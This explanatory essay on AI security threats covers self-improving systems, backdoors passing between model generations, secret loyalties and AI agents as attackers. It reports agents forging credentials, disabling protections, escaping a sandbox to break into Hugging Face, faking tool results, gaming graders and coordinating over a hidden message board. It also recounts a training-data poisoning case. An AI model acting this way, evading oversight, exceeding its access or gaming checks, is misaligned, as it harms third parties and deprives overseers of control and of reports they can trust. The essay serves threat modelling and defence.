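Computing power is the other difficulty. Clymer and colleagues worry most about agents that can reach catastrophic abilities within about a year, with "little compute" and help from a handful of people with generic technical skills. By catastrophic they mean able to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. They suggest that agents might get there by improving the algorithms that make them, or by continually getting better at producing their own training data. They call both routes speculative and accept that AI may never reach this point.

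Their definition of "little" covers anything below 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training. A training run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $140 million at the prices assumed earlier, so the limit is about $14 billion. A system could meet the definition in its developer's data centres even though nearly every thief would find the same improvement far too expensive.

One rough measure of the extra danger is how long the thief would stay ahead of people who simply download the best free model. If the stolen model starts five months ahead (the middle of Haigh's estimate for cyber abilities) and then improves at v times the pace of open-weight models, with v below 1, then

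months ahead = 5 ÷ (1 − v)

A fixed model has a v of 0 and keeps its lead for five months. If the speed of research grows with the square root of computing power, which is only a guess, a thief with 1% of the open-weight developers' computing power would have a v of 0.1 and stay ahead for about 5.6 months. With 25%, the lead would last ten months. A thief with as much computing power as those developers might never lose it.

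By this estimate, a small criminal group gains almost nothing from a stolen system's ability to improve, but a leading state, which already has chips and researchers, could gain a lot. The estimate understates the risk in two ways. A thief could put all its effort into one ability, such as breaking into networks, and progress faster there than developers who want a good general model. An unreleased internal model might also start more than five months ahead.

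### Faults that pass to the next model

Theft leaves the developer's own system unchanged. Banerjee and Aarne divide attacks that do change the system into sabotage, which makes a model perform worse, and subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. Ordinary performance tests will usually reveal sabotage, but subversion is harder to detect, particularly if the model has a backdoor, meaning that it misbehaves only when a certain trigger is present.

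In an automated laboratory, a fault can spread because each model helps to make the next one. A corrupted model might write training data that teaches its successor the same fault. It might also falsify an experiment that would have exposed the fault, or fail to report the fault when asked to evaluate its successor. UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* warns that such misbehaviour could make future models less safe in ways that are hard to detect. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model secretly altered an AI laboratory's experiment and let it appear to have succeeded.

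Every new model is also a chance to catch the fault. Suppose a developer replaces its model every two months, roughly the interval between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. A fault with an 80% chance of surviving each replacement has a 26% chance of surviving all six in a year (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). If the chance is 95% each time, the fault has a 74% chance of lasting the year. An accidental fault may well disappear as the data and methods change, but one that the model actively preserves could last much longer, unless the developer has checks that the model can't influence.

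A single outsider has already corrupted a model through its training data. Banerjee and Aarne describe a security researcher, known as Pliny the Liberator, who planted text in public code that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. The text later let users get around the model's safeguards. The case does not show whether the fault would have survived in a successor model.

Banerjee and Aarne think states are the most likely to attempt this kind of attack and criminals are unlikely to bother, since ransomware and ordinary theft pay better. No public case involves a fault that passed through several generations of automated research, but this is weak evidence of safety. Banerjee points out that the most successful sabotage stays secret, because victims don't like to admit it and attackers have no reason to publicize it.

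### Fake progress

A self-improving system must decide which changes to keep, and an attacker who controls that decision can steer what the system becomes. *Audited Skill-Graph Self-Improvement for Agentic LLMs* (Huang and Huang, 2025) sets out a threat model for this. In the paper's design, an agent improves by collecting skills, which are small reusable programs with stated inputs and outputs. When the agent solves a task, the system turns the useful part of its work into a candidate skill. A separate checker then runs the candidate on tasks that the agent did not use to develop it. If the candidate passes, the system adds it to the collection with a record of the evidence.

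Huang and Huang assume that an attacker can influence which tasks the agent receives, put misleading content in what it reads, and push it towards breaking rules for a better score. An attacker might also tamper with the improvement process itself:

- An altered skill might pass its tests and do something harmful elsewhere.
- An altered checker might approve skills that ought to fail.
- Altered logs might hide failures or record tests that never took place.

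The records would then show progress while the system became less safe or less reliable. If a system really passes 60% of its tests, and an altered checker also accepts a quarter of the failures, the recorded pass rate is 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 70%. The problem would probably get worse over time, because the system would keep every change the checker approved, including those that only exploit the checker's flaw.

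Huang and Huang want an outsider to be able to rerun the tests behind every decision to adopt a skill. Their system records the checker's version and stores a hash of each piece of evidence, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone edits it. The agent cannot write to the checker or the evidence store. Skills can be combined only if the output of one meets the stated requirements of the next. The evaluation specifically checks for gamed scores.

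This defence fails if the attacker controls the checker or can rewrite both the evidence and its hashes. A hash also can't reveal that a test was badly designed. Huang and Huang built only a minimal prototype, on simple tasks with exact answers, and give a plan for evaluating the design but no results. For now, their list of what an attacker would alter is more useful than their defence, which nobody has shown to work on a real AI developer's research.

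### Secret orders from inside

Some people who could corrupt a research system already have permission to change it. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* describes a scenario in which a chief executive replaces employees with obedient AI systems and tells them to make the next generation secretly loyal to the executive. That generation does the same to its successors, and the loyalty eventually reaches military systems. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances a particular person's or organisation's interests without the knowledge of its operators, auditors or users.

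Automation can make a conspiracy easier to hide because fewer people need to take part, and each of them might report it. If a plan needs 20 engineers and each has a 10% chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody does is about 12% (0.9²⁰). If AI does most of the work and only two people know, that chance rises to 81%. The 10% is invented, and the calculation assumes that people decide independently, although real colleagues influence each other. An AI workforce could leave detailed logs that expose the plan, but the person giving the orders might decide who reads them.

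Banerjee and Aarne note that senior executives can often override security controls, explain away unusual access and influence internal reviews. Junior researchers have less authority, but they work directly on the data and weights and attract less attention. American law may not always be a strong deterrent. As far as Banerjee and Aarne know, no court has tested whether the main computer crime statute covers an employee who subverts a model through access the company granted. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* adds that executives and technical leads will be among the last AI replaces, so they will keep their access the longest.

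Banerjee and Aarne believe that today's models lack the awareness and ability to scheme for someone across many different situations. *AIs with Secret Loyalties* makes a largely compatible claim, reporting that simpler secret loyalties can already be trained into open-weight models and that tests that look only at the model's answers can miss them. It also mentions a commercial model that regularly consulted one individual's views before answering some political questions, which shows a bias towards that person but could arise without anyone secretly ordering it.

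A secret loyalty must benefit someone, so auditors can list likely beneficiaries, such as the company's own executives, and test whether the model treats them differently.

### The "bare minimum" proposals of 2025

Clymer and colleagues based their paper on a two-day workshop with 20 participants from universities, industry, civil society and government. They recommend four safeguards and tie them to two levels of automation.

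| By the time AI agents can … | Developers should … | To prevent … |
|---|---|---|
| Automate most internal research | Thoroughly understand how they train their systems, test them and show that they are safe | Sabotage of safety work |
| Automate most internal research | Detect agents that seriously misuse computing power | Secret training runs and other unauthorised research |
| Improve rapidly to catastrophic abilities | Quickly tell their home governments about any catastrophic risks | Governments falling behind events |
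| Improve rapidly to catastrophic abilities | Stop outsiders, employees and AI systems from stealing critical software | The spread of dangerous systems |

They consider research mostly automated once a company would lose more productivity by giving up its agents than by laying off half its software engineers and researchers. METR's estimates imply that Anthropic's models would have improved about 40% more slowly without AI's help. If losing half those staff would slow Anthropic by less than 40%, the company had probably reached this level by October 2026. This comparison is rough because METR measured how fast the models improved at well-specified tasks, not how productive the company was.

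The first recommendation gets harder to follow as automation increases, because automated researchers would write far more than people could read. Clymer and colleagues ask developers to understand only the details that matter for safety, but someone still has to identify those details. They also advise against relying on AI to judge safety evidence without a strong reason to trust the AI.

They observed in 2025 that government institutes tested models only before public release and had no way to track what companies used internally. METR, which is not a government body, has since examined some of this internal use at Anthropic.

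None of the four recommendations deals well with a corrupt chief executive. Each relies on the developer to protect its own systems, and the person in charge could weaken the monitoring or decide what to tell the government. Clymer and colleagues mention rogue employees, but their proposals work best when the leadership is honest.

They also estimated that most of these safety practices would take more than two years to prepare. A company that started when the paper came out in April 2025 would therefore not be ready before the spring of 2027.

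### Two cases from autumn 2026

In October 2026, Cathedral, a cybersecurity start-up only a few months old, reported that its AI agents had got into Anthropic's business systems. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* says Cathedral's human researchers first tried for a few days and failed, and that the agents then got in through other companies' business software in less than 12 hours. They reached meeting transcripts, salary data, job offers and internal messages.

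Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached data in a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, including contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners. It said Cathedral did not reach source code or model weights. Its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and Anthropic cut off the access the same day. Inc. Russia, summarising The Washington Post, reports no sign that anyone else used the flaws.

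Cathedral was taking part in an Anthropic programme that pays outsiders to find weaknesses. Anthropic says Cathedral broke the rules by not disclosing everything it had done, and that it exaggerated the consequences for national security. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with industry practice. It sells cybersecurity services to the US government, so it benefits from alarming results. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings and called them serious. He thought Anthropic could have managed its software suppliers better.

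It is unclear from the break-in whether Cathedral's agents could have reached the weights or changed a training run, because Anthropic cut off their access. Research methods may have been more exposed than weights. According to Inc. Russia, the agents found a way to reach internal messages in which staff discuss advanced models. A list of salaries and job offers could also help a spy choose whom to recruit. The Binance thieves similarly began by learning which employees worked on the wallets.

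The other case involves an alleged insider at OpenAI. AP's *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* reports that the company found an audio recorder hidden behind a television on 30 September 2026. The FBI arrested an engineer on 9 October, and prosecutors charged him with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026) says he had worked at OpenAI since July 2025 and that the device's contents were encrypted. The complaint alleges that OpenAI's security staff found a similar recorder in a bag with his identification.

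The engineer pleaded not guilty, the Chinese news site Ifeng reported in November. OpenAI fired him and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. According to the complaint, he had no permission to be in the room, so he is accused of exceeding his access, not of secretly redirecting a system he was authorised to run.

If the allegation is true, an employee left a recorder in an executive conference room for about two days, which could have exposed research plans without anyone touching a research computer. The complaint contains no explanation of what he might have wanted to do with the recordings, so the case is not evidence of state espionage. Nobody has charged him with stealing or sabotaging an AI system.

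## When the AI system itself is modelled as the attacker

Much of security relies on people having something to lose. The OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recorder, for example, risked losing a job and going to prison. When an AI system attacks without a person directing it, there is nobody to deter or arrest during the attack. The system also doesn't have to wait for a person to approve its next step, whereas the operators of the 2025 espionage campaign gave approval before each break-in. It may also start inside the network it attacks, because its owner put it there.

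The defender also has an advantage, because the system's owner can usually switch it off, read its logs and change its instructions, which nobody can do to a foreign intelligence service. How much this helps depends on how the system came to attack and how soon someone notices.

### Three routes to loss of control

The researchers who defined HACCAs describe three ways operators could lose control of one. Its goals may differ from theirs, an adversary may sabotage or hijack it, or failures may cascade through a group of interacting agents. All three can also happen with less capable agents.

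Goals can go wrong in training. If a developer rewards an agent for passing tests and it passes some by cheating, it learns to cheat. Any harm is then a side effect of doing what training rewarded. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) adds that computing power and continued operation help with almost any goal, so an agent might seek them even though nobody trained it to. The paper cites a British project that searched more than 183,000 publicly shared AI conversations and found 698 credible incidents of scheming between October 2025 and March 2026, about 0.4% of the conversations. People tend to share the strange ones, so the true rate in ordinary use is probably lower. The monthly number of incidents rose almost fivefold, though growing use of AI could explain part of the rise.

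In a hijacking, a human attacker influences a company's agent. Gekker and colleagues point out that this gives the attacker a skilled helper inside the network, often with wide permissions. Because the agent may be able to choose its own next steps, defenders can't count on spotting messages between it and the attacker, and the attacker may not control what the agent does later.

A cascade can happen without any agent being badly faulty. One agent insists that a task must succeed, a second responds by trying something risky, and a third copies whatever worked.

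The HACCA researchers thought that early systems were unlikely to escape control for long, because a rogue system would have to keep itself running while people tried to shut it down. This is a good argument about survival, but it doesn't rule out a short attack. An attack can do its damage in a weekend, while the owner is still paying for the computers and the system doesn't yet have to sustain itself.

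### A profile of an AI threat actor

Analysts often describe an intruder with the Diamond Model, whose four parts are the adversary, its capability, its infrastructure and its victim. Bollinger and colleagues interviewed 14 specialists and filled in the model for an AI agent that escapes its developer and gathers resources. The resulting profile omits the usual assumptions that attackers have human motives, work at human speed and face human limits on thinking and organisation.

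| Part | What analysts look for in people | What they would look for in an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary | Ideology, associates, private messages | A lineage: the developer, training and deployment that produced it |
| Capability | Skills and tools that change over months | Abilities that grow as it obtains more computing power |
| Infrastructure | Rented servers and stolen accounts | Access to a model provider or copies of its own weights, and some way to pay |
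| Victim | Somebody the attacker chose | Whoever happens to hold what it needs, starting with its developer |

The lineage gives investigators somewhere to start, although the trail fades if the agent moves to infrastructure of its own.

Bollinger and colleagues also profile an agent that an organisation has installed on purpose. In their example, an agent managing military supplies drifts away from what commanders intend over six months, while its explanations satisfy the people who check on it. The Diamond Model fits this case badly because there is no break-in, perhaps no single incident, and the victim is also the operator. Bollinger and colleagues still think this case deserves attention first, because current systems already have the abilities it requires.

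Gekker and colleagues look at the same problem from the defender's side. Traditional security is designed for a few trusted insiders with wide access, or many users with little. An AI agent can have an employee's access and run in thousands of copies at machine speed, which could overwhelm any check that takes up staff time. But without a person's help, it can't do some things an ordinary human can, such as plug in a USB stick, follow someone through a secure door or read a password in a paper notebook.

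Copies also weaken the common rule that two people must approve a dangerous action. The rule works because two people seldom make the same mistake. If two independent reviewers each miss a harmful request 10% of the time, both miss it only 1% of the time. Agents trained on similar data may share a blind spot, and in the worst case the second reviewer adds nothing and the figure stays at 10%. (These percentages are invented.)

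### Does this treat software as if it had motives?

Calling a program a "threat actor" seems to credit it with a will of its own. Bollinger and colleagues take this objection seriously and cite critics who compare some AI safety research with work from the 1970s that overstated apes' language abilities. They say they use phrases such as "pursuing goals" only as a convenient vocabulary for analysts. One interviewee went further and argued that defenders can observe behaviour but never detect goals.

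To judge whether a security control is adequate, a defender needs to know what the AI system can do, what it can access and how it tends to act when something blocks it. The threat model does not need to include the system's motives, because proof that the system feels no malice would not make the control any stronger.

Unlike mindless hazards such as storms, an agent responds to defences. If one route is blocked, it might try another, so a defender who plans only for random failures will underestimate it.

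Leaving out motives makes it harder for defenders to guess what an attacker will target. Banks, for example, know that robbers want money. For an AI agent, the best substitute for a motive is probably its task. The defender can ask which resources would raise the agent's score on that task, and who holds them.

### Routine work in a simulated office

Irregular's *Emergent Cyber Behavior* describes an experiment on how agents act when something blocks them. Irregular built the network of a fictional company, MegaCorp, and gave three routine jobs to agents based on leading models. The agents' standing instructions did not mention security or hacking.

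- A team of research agents had to fetch a document from the company's internal wiki. The wiki denied access, but the lead agent would not accept this as a reason to fail. Its assistant eventually forged an administrator's credentials and got the document.
- A backup agent had to download a file that turned out to be malicious software. When the computer's protection blocked the file, the agent found an administrator's password and switched the protection off.
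- A writing agent and a reviewing agent had to turn technical documents into social media posts. A user asked for a post that contained login details. The reviewer refused, the writer argued until it gave in, and together they disguised the password so that the company's filter missed it.

Irregular saw such behaviour in "a meaningful fraction of runs" and names four causes: the agents had general-purpose tools, their instructions told them to keep going despite errors, models with a lot of security knowledge tend to treat a refusal as a problem to solve, and agents that work together can urge each other on. Companies often choose the first two conditions deliberately because they make agents more useful.

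The full report distinguishes an agent hijacked by an outsider from one that becomes a threat through its own decisions, and Irregular set out to study only the second kind. The social media job falls between the two, since the user who asked for the login details was malicious. The wiki and backup jobs are clearer evidence of the second kind. Even there, Irregular had built a network with a password and a secret key within the agents' reach, though careless companies also leave such credentials exposed.

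### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems without being told to. Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets.

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden code as proof. It has 898 tasks. OpenAI says that 198 of them had never been solved by any model in its internal tests, and some are probably impossible. From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. About 95% of the agents later involved in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

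Late on 8 July, an agent with an impossible task found it could leave notes for other agents in an internal service meant only to supply software. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files this way by the end of 13 July. About 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. One person spending ten seconds on each message or file would need 24 working days to look through them all.

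The agents were fairly well organised. They gave tasks to "owners", and some let others veto risky plans. One agent sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. After an agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. They also interfered with each other's work, and one group overwrote work that another agent had asked everyone to leave alone.

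The agents escaped their isolation and reached the internet by exploiting previously unknown flaws in the software service. There they found Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed. Between Saturday 11 July and Monday 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face's production systems. They ran code on 41 of the server processes that handle datasets, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They gained administrator-level access to several groups of machines less than 13 hours after getting into the first of these processes.

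OpenAI says the agents wanted to cheat by finding solutions to the test, while METR thinks they mainly wanted to know how the test was scored. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the hidden codes without solving the tasks. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that a grader would check their transcripts and reject any code they had obtained the wrong way. Of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruits, 97 mentioned the scorer among their reasons and 89 mentioned solutions or records of other attempts, so both accounts have support.

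The agents broke into another company to get around a check that, as far as METR could tell, OpenAI never ran. They could have got full marks by handing in the codes they had calculated.

Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July and announced a security incident on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked whether its own data was safe. On 19 July one of OpenAI's monitoring tools flagged unusual activity in its research systems, which at first seemed unrelated to the break-in. Investigators then found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face confirmed on 20 July that it had replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. OpenAI told Hugging Face about the connection that day and the public the day after.

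Most of the agents had stopped before Hugging Face shut them out. A large share of them, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and METR doesn't know why. It is therefore unclear how far the attack would have gone.

### Which assumptions failed

The hypothetical company with a coding agent assumed that the agent would stay in its sandbox and do harm only if a person misled it. OpenAI's precautions relied on similar assumptions.

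| Assumption | What happened |
|---|---|
| The sandbox holds. | Agents got out through flaws that nobody had known about. |
| Agents with separate tasks work separately. | About 1,200 of them shared discoveries, tools and stolen credentials. |
| An intruder gives up when the prize is not worth the effort. | Agents worked for days on tasks that many of them had already judged impossible. |
| Each attacker looks after itself. | Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to get information for the others. |
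| Staff will recognise a warning. | On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged related activity, and on-call staff advised that the test could continue. |
| The records show what took place. | METR found faked tool results in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. |
| Removing the attackers ends the attack. | On 19 July, agents based on another internal model used keys and code that earlier agents had left behind. |

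The faked results were small trials of a technique for fooling the grader. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors use. METR did find altered results in the transcripts it received, and could not rule out subtler changes.

OpenAI concludes that organisations should stop assuming that sophisticated attacks need continuous human direction, or that "the attention and coordination limits of individual human attackers" will limit an attack. The incident supports both points well. It is weaker evidence that agents can defeat a well-guarded company, because they first got into Hugging Face with credentials that anyone could have found online. However, they did discover new flaws in widely used software.

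Some of the failures were human. Agents in training runs had left each other notes since 12 May, and an OpenAI team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access around 26 May. In early July the agents' traffic overloaded the software service, and staff found that an intruder had gained administrator rights there. OpenAI fixed the flaw and resumed testing on 7 July, but the leaders handling incidents did not realise how much the communication between agents mattered. OpenAI now accepts that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

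The incident also tests the AI attacker's profile. Bollinger and colleagues published it on 23 June and said that nobody had yet confirmed a real case. Just over two weeks later, the agents fitted much of it. They moved fast, their victim was incidental, and traces of their lineage (including the name of an OpenAI server) helped the two companies connect their investigations. Self-preservation is central to the profile, but these agents did not protect themselves consistently. Several ran experiments that would probably ruin their own attempt, sometimes because others had pressed them to, and in one case the agent giving approval asked whether the volunteer accepted "permadeath".

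### How unusual the conditions were

OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber work to measure everything the models could do. In later experiments with the instructions and software that its customers get, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. These are OpenAI's own preliminary results. Even if they hold, a company that ran 100 times as many agents on tasks equally likely to prompt this behaviour would expect about as many incidents as before.

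The research model's training was also unusual. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents, and some training tasks accidentally rewarded cheating. For example, one agent had to recreate a program it was not allowed to see, but it found a way to copy the original and got the reward. Over one training run, agents increasingly probed off-limits parts of their environment.

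The impossible tasks seem to have triggered this behaviour. The never-solved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so a never-solved task was almost 50 times as likely to be discussed as any other.

The number of agents also helped. If only one agent in 10,000 would ever start such a message board, there is still an 86% chance that at least one of 20,000 independent agents does so. Once the board exists, the others only have to find it.

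These conditions make an accident like this less likely in an ordinary product. They offer little reassurance about a deliberate attacker, who can leave out the safeguards, train the system to persist and give it impossible targets. OpenAI expects attackers to do this soon.

IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) places three recent incidents with OpenAI and Anthropic models at Level 2 of the institute's 0-to-5 loss-of-control scale. In one of them, a Claude agent used social engineering (manipulating people to gain access) during a cyber test that Britain's AISI had permitted. By contrast, when one of the agents that attacked Hugging Face suggested emailing a researcher to ask for access to a dataset, another vetoed the idea as social engineering.

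Investigators also had to rely on AI to find out what had happened. METR sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to OpenAI's offices for six days. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had itself taken part in the attack. The model made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agents in the transcripts. In one case it failed to make clear that a disguised change to Hugging Face's code was malicious. METR could not rule out that the model had lied. OpenAI also decided which dates the investigation covered and could remove confidential details from the report.

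The count of agents on the message board is more reliable than the tallies of their reasons because it comes largely from a simple text search.

### How cheating spreads among agents

When the attack began, 533 agents had already been on the message board for some hours, and more than 90% of them soon joined in. Many had written in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One acknowledged this, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

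Redwood Research suggests the habit comes from training. Developers teach agents to cooperate with helper agents, and this may turn into a general tendency to do what other agents ask and copy what they do. If so, defenders cannot assume that agents fail independently, because one bad agent can recruit the rest.

It is less certain how strongly the agents influenced each other. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already exploring ways to cheat, so the group may have consisted largely of agents that needed little persuasion.

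Some agents resist when others cheat. tbreak describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which agents worked together on mathematical proofs. After 37 genuine solutions, one agent found a way to get fake proofs past the automatic checker. The trick spread through a shared library and helped the group clear the remaining 34 problems in 27 minutes. About 24% of the agents acted as whistleblowers by checking the fakes, warning others or filing complaints, but they had no way to stop the cheating.

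### Hostile intent or harmful effect?

A threat model would be of little use to Hugging Face if it left out the attack on the company because the agents weren't adversaries in the everyday sense of meaning harm. They probably weren't. Nothing suggests that they wanted to hurt the company, and one decided against deleting or restarting its machines because of the ethical risk.

Defining the word by harmful effect makes it too broad. Bollinger and colleagues describe an Amazon coding agent that was making a routine repair in December 2025. It chose to delete and rebuild a live system as the most efficient solution, which caused a 13-hour outage. This was harmful, but the agent had permission to make the change and did not have to defeat any safeguard.

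For threat modelling, it is more useful to ask whether the system works around the controls that people have put in its way.

| Case | Did anyone intend harm? | Was there harm? | Did the system work around controls? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign of 2025 | Yes, the operators | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon outage | No | Yes | No |
| Irregular's backup agent | No | Yes, in a simulation | Yes |
| Hugging Face attack | No sign of it | Yes | Yes |

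Ordinary safety engineering, such as narrower permissions or a second approval before anyone deletes a live system, would probably have been enough to prevent the Amazon outage. Irregular's backup agent disabled a simple barrier, so its owner needs defences designed for an opponent. The military supply system in the second profile is a borderline case because it never breaks a rule. But human supervision is also a control, and a system whose explanations mislead its supervisors is working around that control.

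Intent still helps predict when an attack will end. An intelligence service that wants to damage a company will keep looking for ways to do it. One of the main coordinators on the message board had helpers search Hugging Face's network for a link to the machines used in the test. The helpers found none, and the coordinator seems to have lost interest in the attack.

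## Why the adversarial use of a self-improving system is hard to anticipate

OpenAI had considered what its test agents might do, and the agents still broke most of its assumptions within a week. One company's planning may simply have been poor. But there is also a general argument that any such plan will go out of date when the attacker is a self-improving system or uses one. It has four premises:

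1. A threat model fixes what the attacker can do.
2. A self-improving system may gain abilities after someone has measured it.
3. Attackers look for what the defenders did not list.
4. Defenders revise their threat models more slowly than the systems change.

If all of these premises hold, a list of expected attacks may be out of date by the time a defender needs it. There are objections to each premise, and some are good.

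### Listing attacks or limiting access

Nobody can plan against an attacker whose abilities are undefined, so every threat model makes some fixed assumption about the attacker. Often it assumes the attacker will use techniques from a list, such as MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue, which is a weak guide to attacks that nobody has tried yet.

A threat model can specify the attacker's resources and access instead of its techniques. RAND's levels limit staff, time and money without naming techniques. A computer with no network connection cannot send data over a network, however capable the program on it. Bollinger and colleagues point out that access depends on where a system is used, so the same model poses different threats in a defence ministry, a hospital supply chain and a trading firm. The defender has to work out the limits separately for each place.

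Assumptions about access can be wrong too. OpenAI's test agents had no direct internet connection, but they could reach a shared, internet-connected service that fetched software for them. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* gives another example. Earlier in 2026, the security company Check Point showed that ChatGPT's sandbox blocked ordinary web requests but let through another kind of traffic, which could secretly carry data out and commands in. OpenAI fixed this on 20 February, and there was no evidence of real attacks that used it.

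A limit on access is still easier to check than a list of future attacks, because a tester can try to cross the limit, but nobody can test whether the list is complete.

### Abilities that appear after the test

A system can change after a test, and the test may also have missed abilities the system already had. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) calls the second problem the capability elicitation problem. If testers cannot get a system to do something, they don't know whether it is unable to or whether they have not found the right way to ask. In one experiment the paper cites, adding "Take a deep breath" to a request improved the results. In a more serious case, XBOW doubled GPT-5's hacking performance with better scaffolding.

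*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that people new to a test environment spend the first part of a test finding their way around. A short test can therefore understate what an attacker with several months would achieve.

Tests of single agents can also be misleading. METR found that the agents in the Hugging Face attack together reached milestones that none of them could have reached alone. The research model behind most of the attack had trained during the weeks when earlier agents were leaving each other notes. OpenAI found that agents sometimes learned to improvise communication channels during training, and that training then reinforced the habit.

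One objection is that better ideas do not produce money, chips or physical access. A program made twice as efficient still needs half the computing power it did before, and an agent still needs somebody to open the door of a locked building. This objection is strong for attacks that mainly require computing power or physical work, but much weaker for ordinary network break-ins. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run through AISI's hardened test network cost only $168.

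### New attacks and old weaknesses

An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that attackers routinely devise new ways to get harmful behaviour out of new models, and it cites a study with more than 60,000 successful attacks. *Agentic AI Security* (2025), a survey, suggests that many defences fail soon after their release because researchers mostly test them against a fixed set of attacks, rather than against someone who knows how the defence works and changes tactics to beat it.

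The main objection comes from the SANS analysis, published shortly after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the attack on Hugging Face. It describes the agents' methods as mundane, since they relied heavily on exposed passwords and keys, as human intruders do. In this view, the attacker's speed and autonomy are new, "not the moves it makes".

Later reports have weakened some of the supporting evidence. SANS Internet Storm Center said that the strongest models solved only about 10 to 20% of the tasks in tests such as ExploitGym. OpenAI's later report implies that its models had solved 700 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks at least once, though over many attempts. SANS also advised readers to treat OpenAI's account as marketing until somebody corroborated it. In August, METR corroborated much of the account of the agents' behaviour.

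The conclusion about the moves has held up better. The Binance thieves used doctored software and a fake job interview, and exploit_agent attacked flaws that software makers had already fixed. The agents in July did find new flaws, but even a defender who didn't foresee them could predict that an intruder would look for passwords and use them to get further. OpenAI thinks that agents "do not rewrite the rules" of intrusions, and recommends familiar measures such as narrow permissions and strong logins.

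However, a fast system can combine known weaknesses into new attacks. Suppose a company knows of 50 weaknesses, none of which is dangerous alone. They form 19,600 groups of three. An expert who needs ten minutes to judge each group would take more than 400 working days to check them all, so a human attacker or defender is unlikely to do it, but a large number of agents could. OpenAI warns about such combinations, which someone who assesses each weakness separately may miss.

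### How fast defenders revise

Some simple arithmetic shows how far a threat model can fall behind. If an ability doubles every d months, the defender reviews the threat model every R months, and each change takes L months to put in place, then just before the next change takes effect

growth since the last review = 2^((R + L) ÷ d)

AISI's estimate of the doubling time for time horizons on cyber tasks, 4.7 months, gives these figures:

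| Time between reviews | Time to make changes | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 3 months | 9.1 times |
| 6 months | 3 months | 3.8 times |
| 3 months | 1 month | 1.8 times |

A ninefold increase in time horizon is large enough that a plan should account for it, even though it does not make an attacker nine times as dangerous.

On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI staff closed the routes that agents had used to take over the software service, but by 8 July other agents had found new ones. Faster repairs would not have been enough, because the staff had fixed particular flaws without revising the assumption that agents with separate tasks would work separately.

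Defenders can use the same AI to work faster. OpenAI recommends that companies have their own agents constantly try to break their security rules, because networks change quickly and several harmless-looking changes can add up to a gap. But defenders may face restrictions that attackers avoid. When Hugging Face's engineers tried to investigate the attack with leading commercial models, safeguards rejected the malicious code they submitted as evidence. According to Defense One's *July’s breakout at OpenAI was far more complex than initially realized*, OpenAI's tools were among those that blocked them. The engineers switched to GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own computers. SANS advises companies to try their tools on real malicious files before an emergency.

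### Assuming the attacker can do anything

A defender who takes the four premises too seriously may conclude that the attacker can do anything. This is a mistake too, because it gives no guidance on what to protect first. The value of a defence is roughly

benefit = (chance of loss without it − chance of loss with it) × size of the loss

Suppose a company has two assets worth $10 million each. Stronger logins would cut the yearly chance of the first being stolen from 30% to 10%, and new encryption would cut the chance for the second from 1% to 0.5%. The logins would reduce expected losses by $2 million a year and the encryption by $50,000. But if the attacker can do anything, both thefts are certain with or without the defences, so the company has no reason to buy either.

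Something like this happened in public in late November 2026. That year OpenAI and Anthropic had published AI-assisted proofs of several famous conjectures, including the Riemann hypothesis, and rumours spread that an AI company could also break RSA, one of the most widely used encryption methods. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026) traces some of these rumours. On 24 November the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in a blog comment that he had heard many of them but didn't know how much to believe them. Four days later an app developer repeated the claim on social media, and Elon Musk replied that he had heard it from a few people. Ciaran Martin, formerly of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the AI companies' silence "a clown show".

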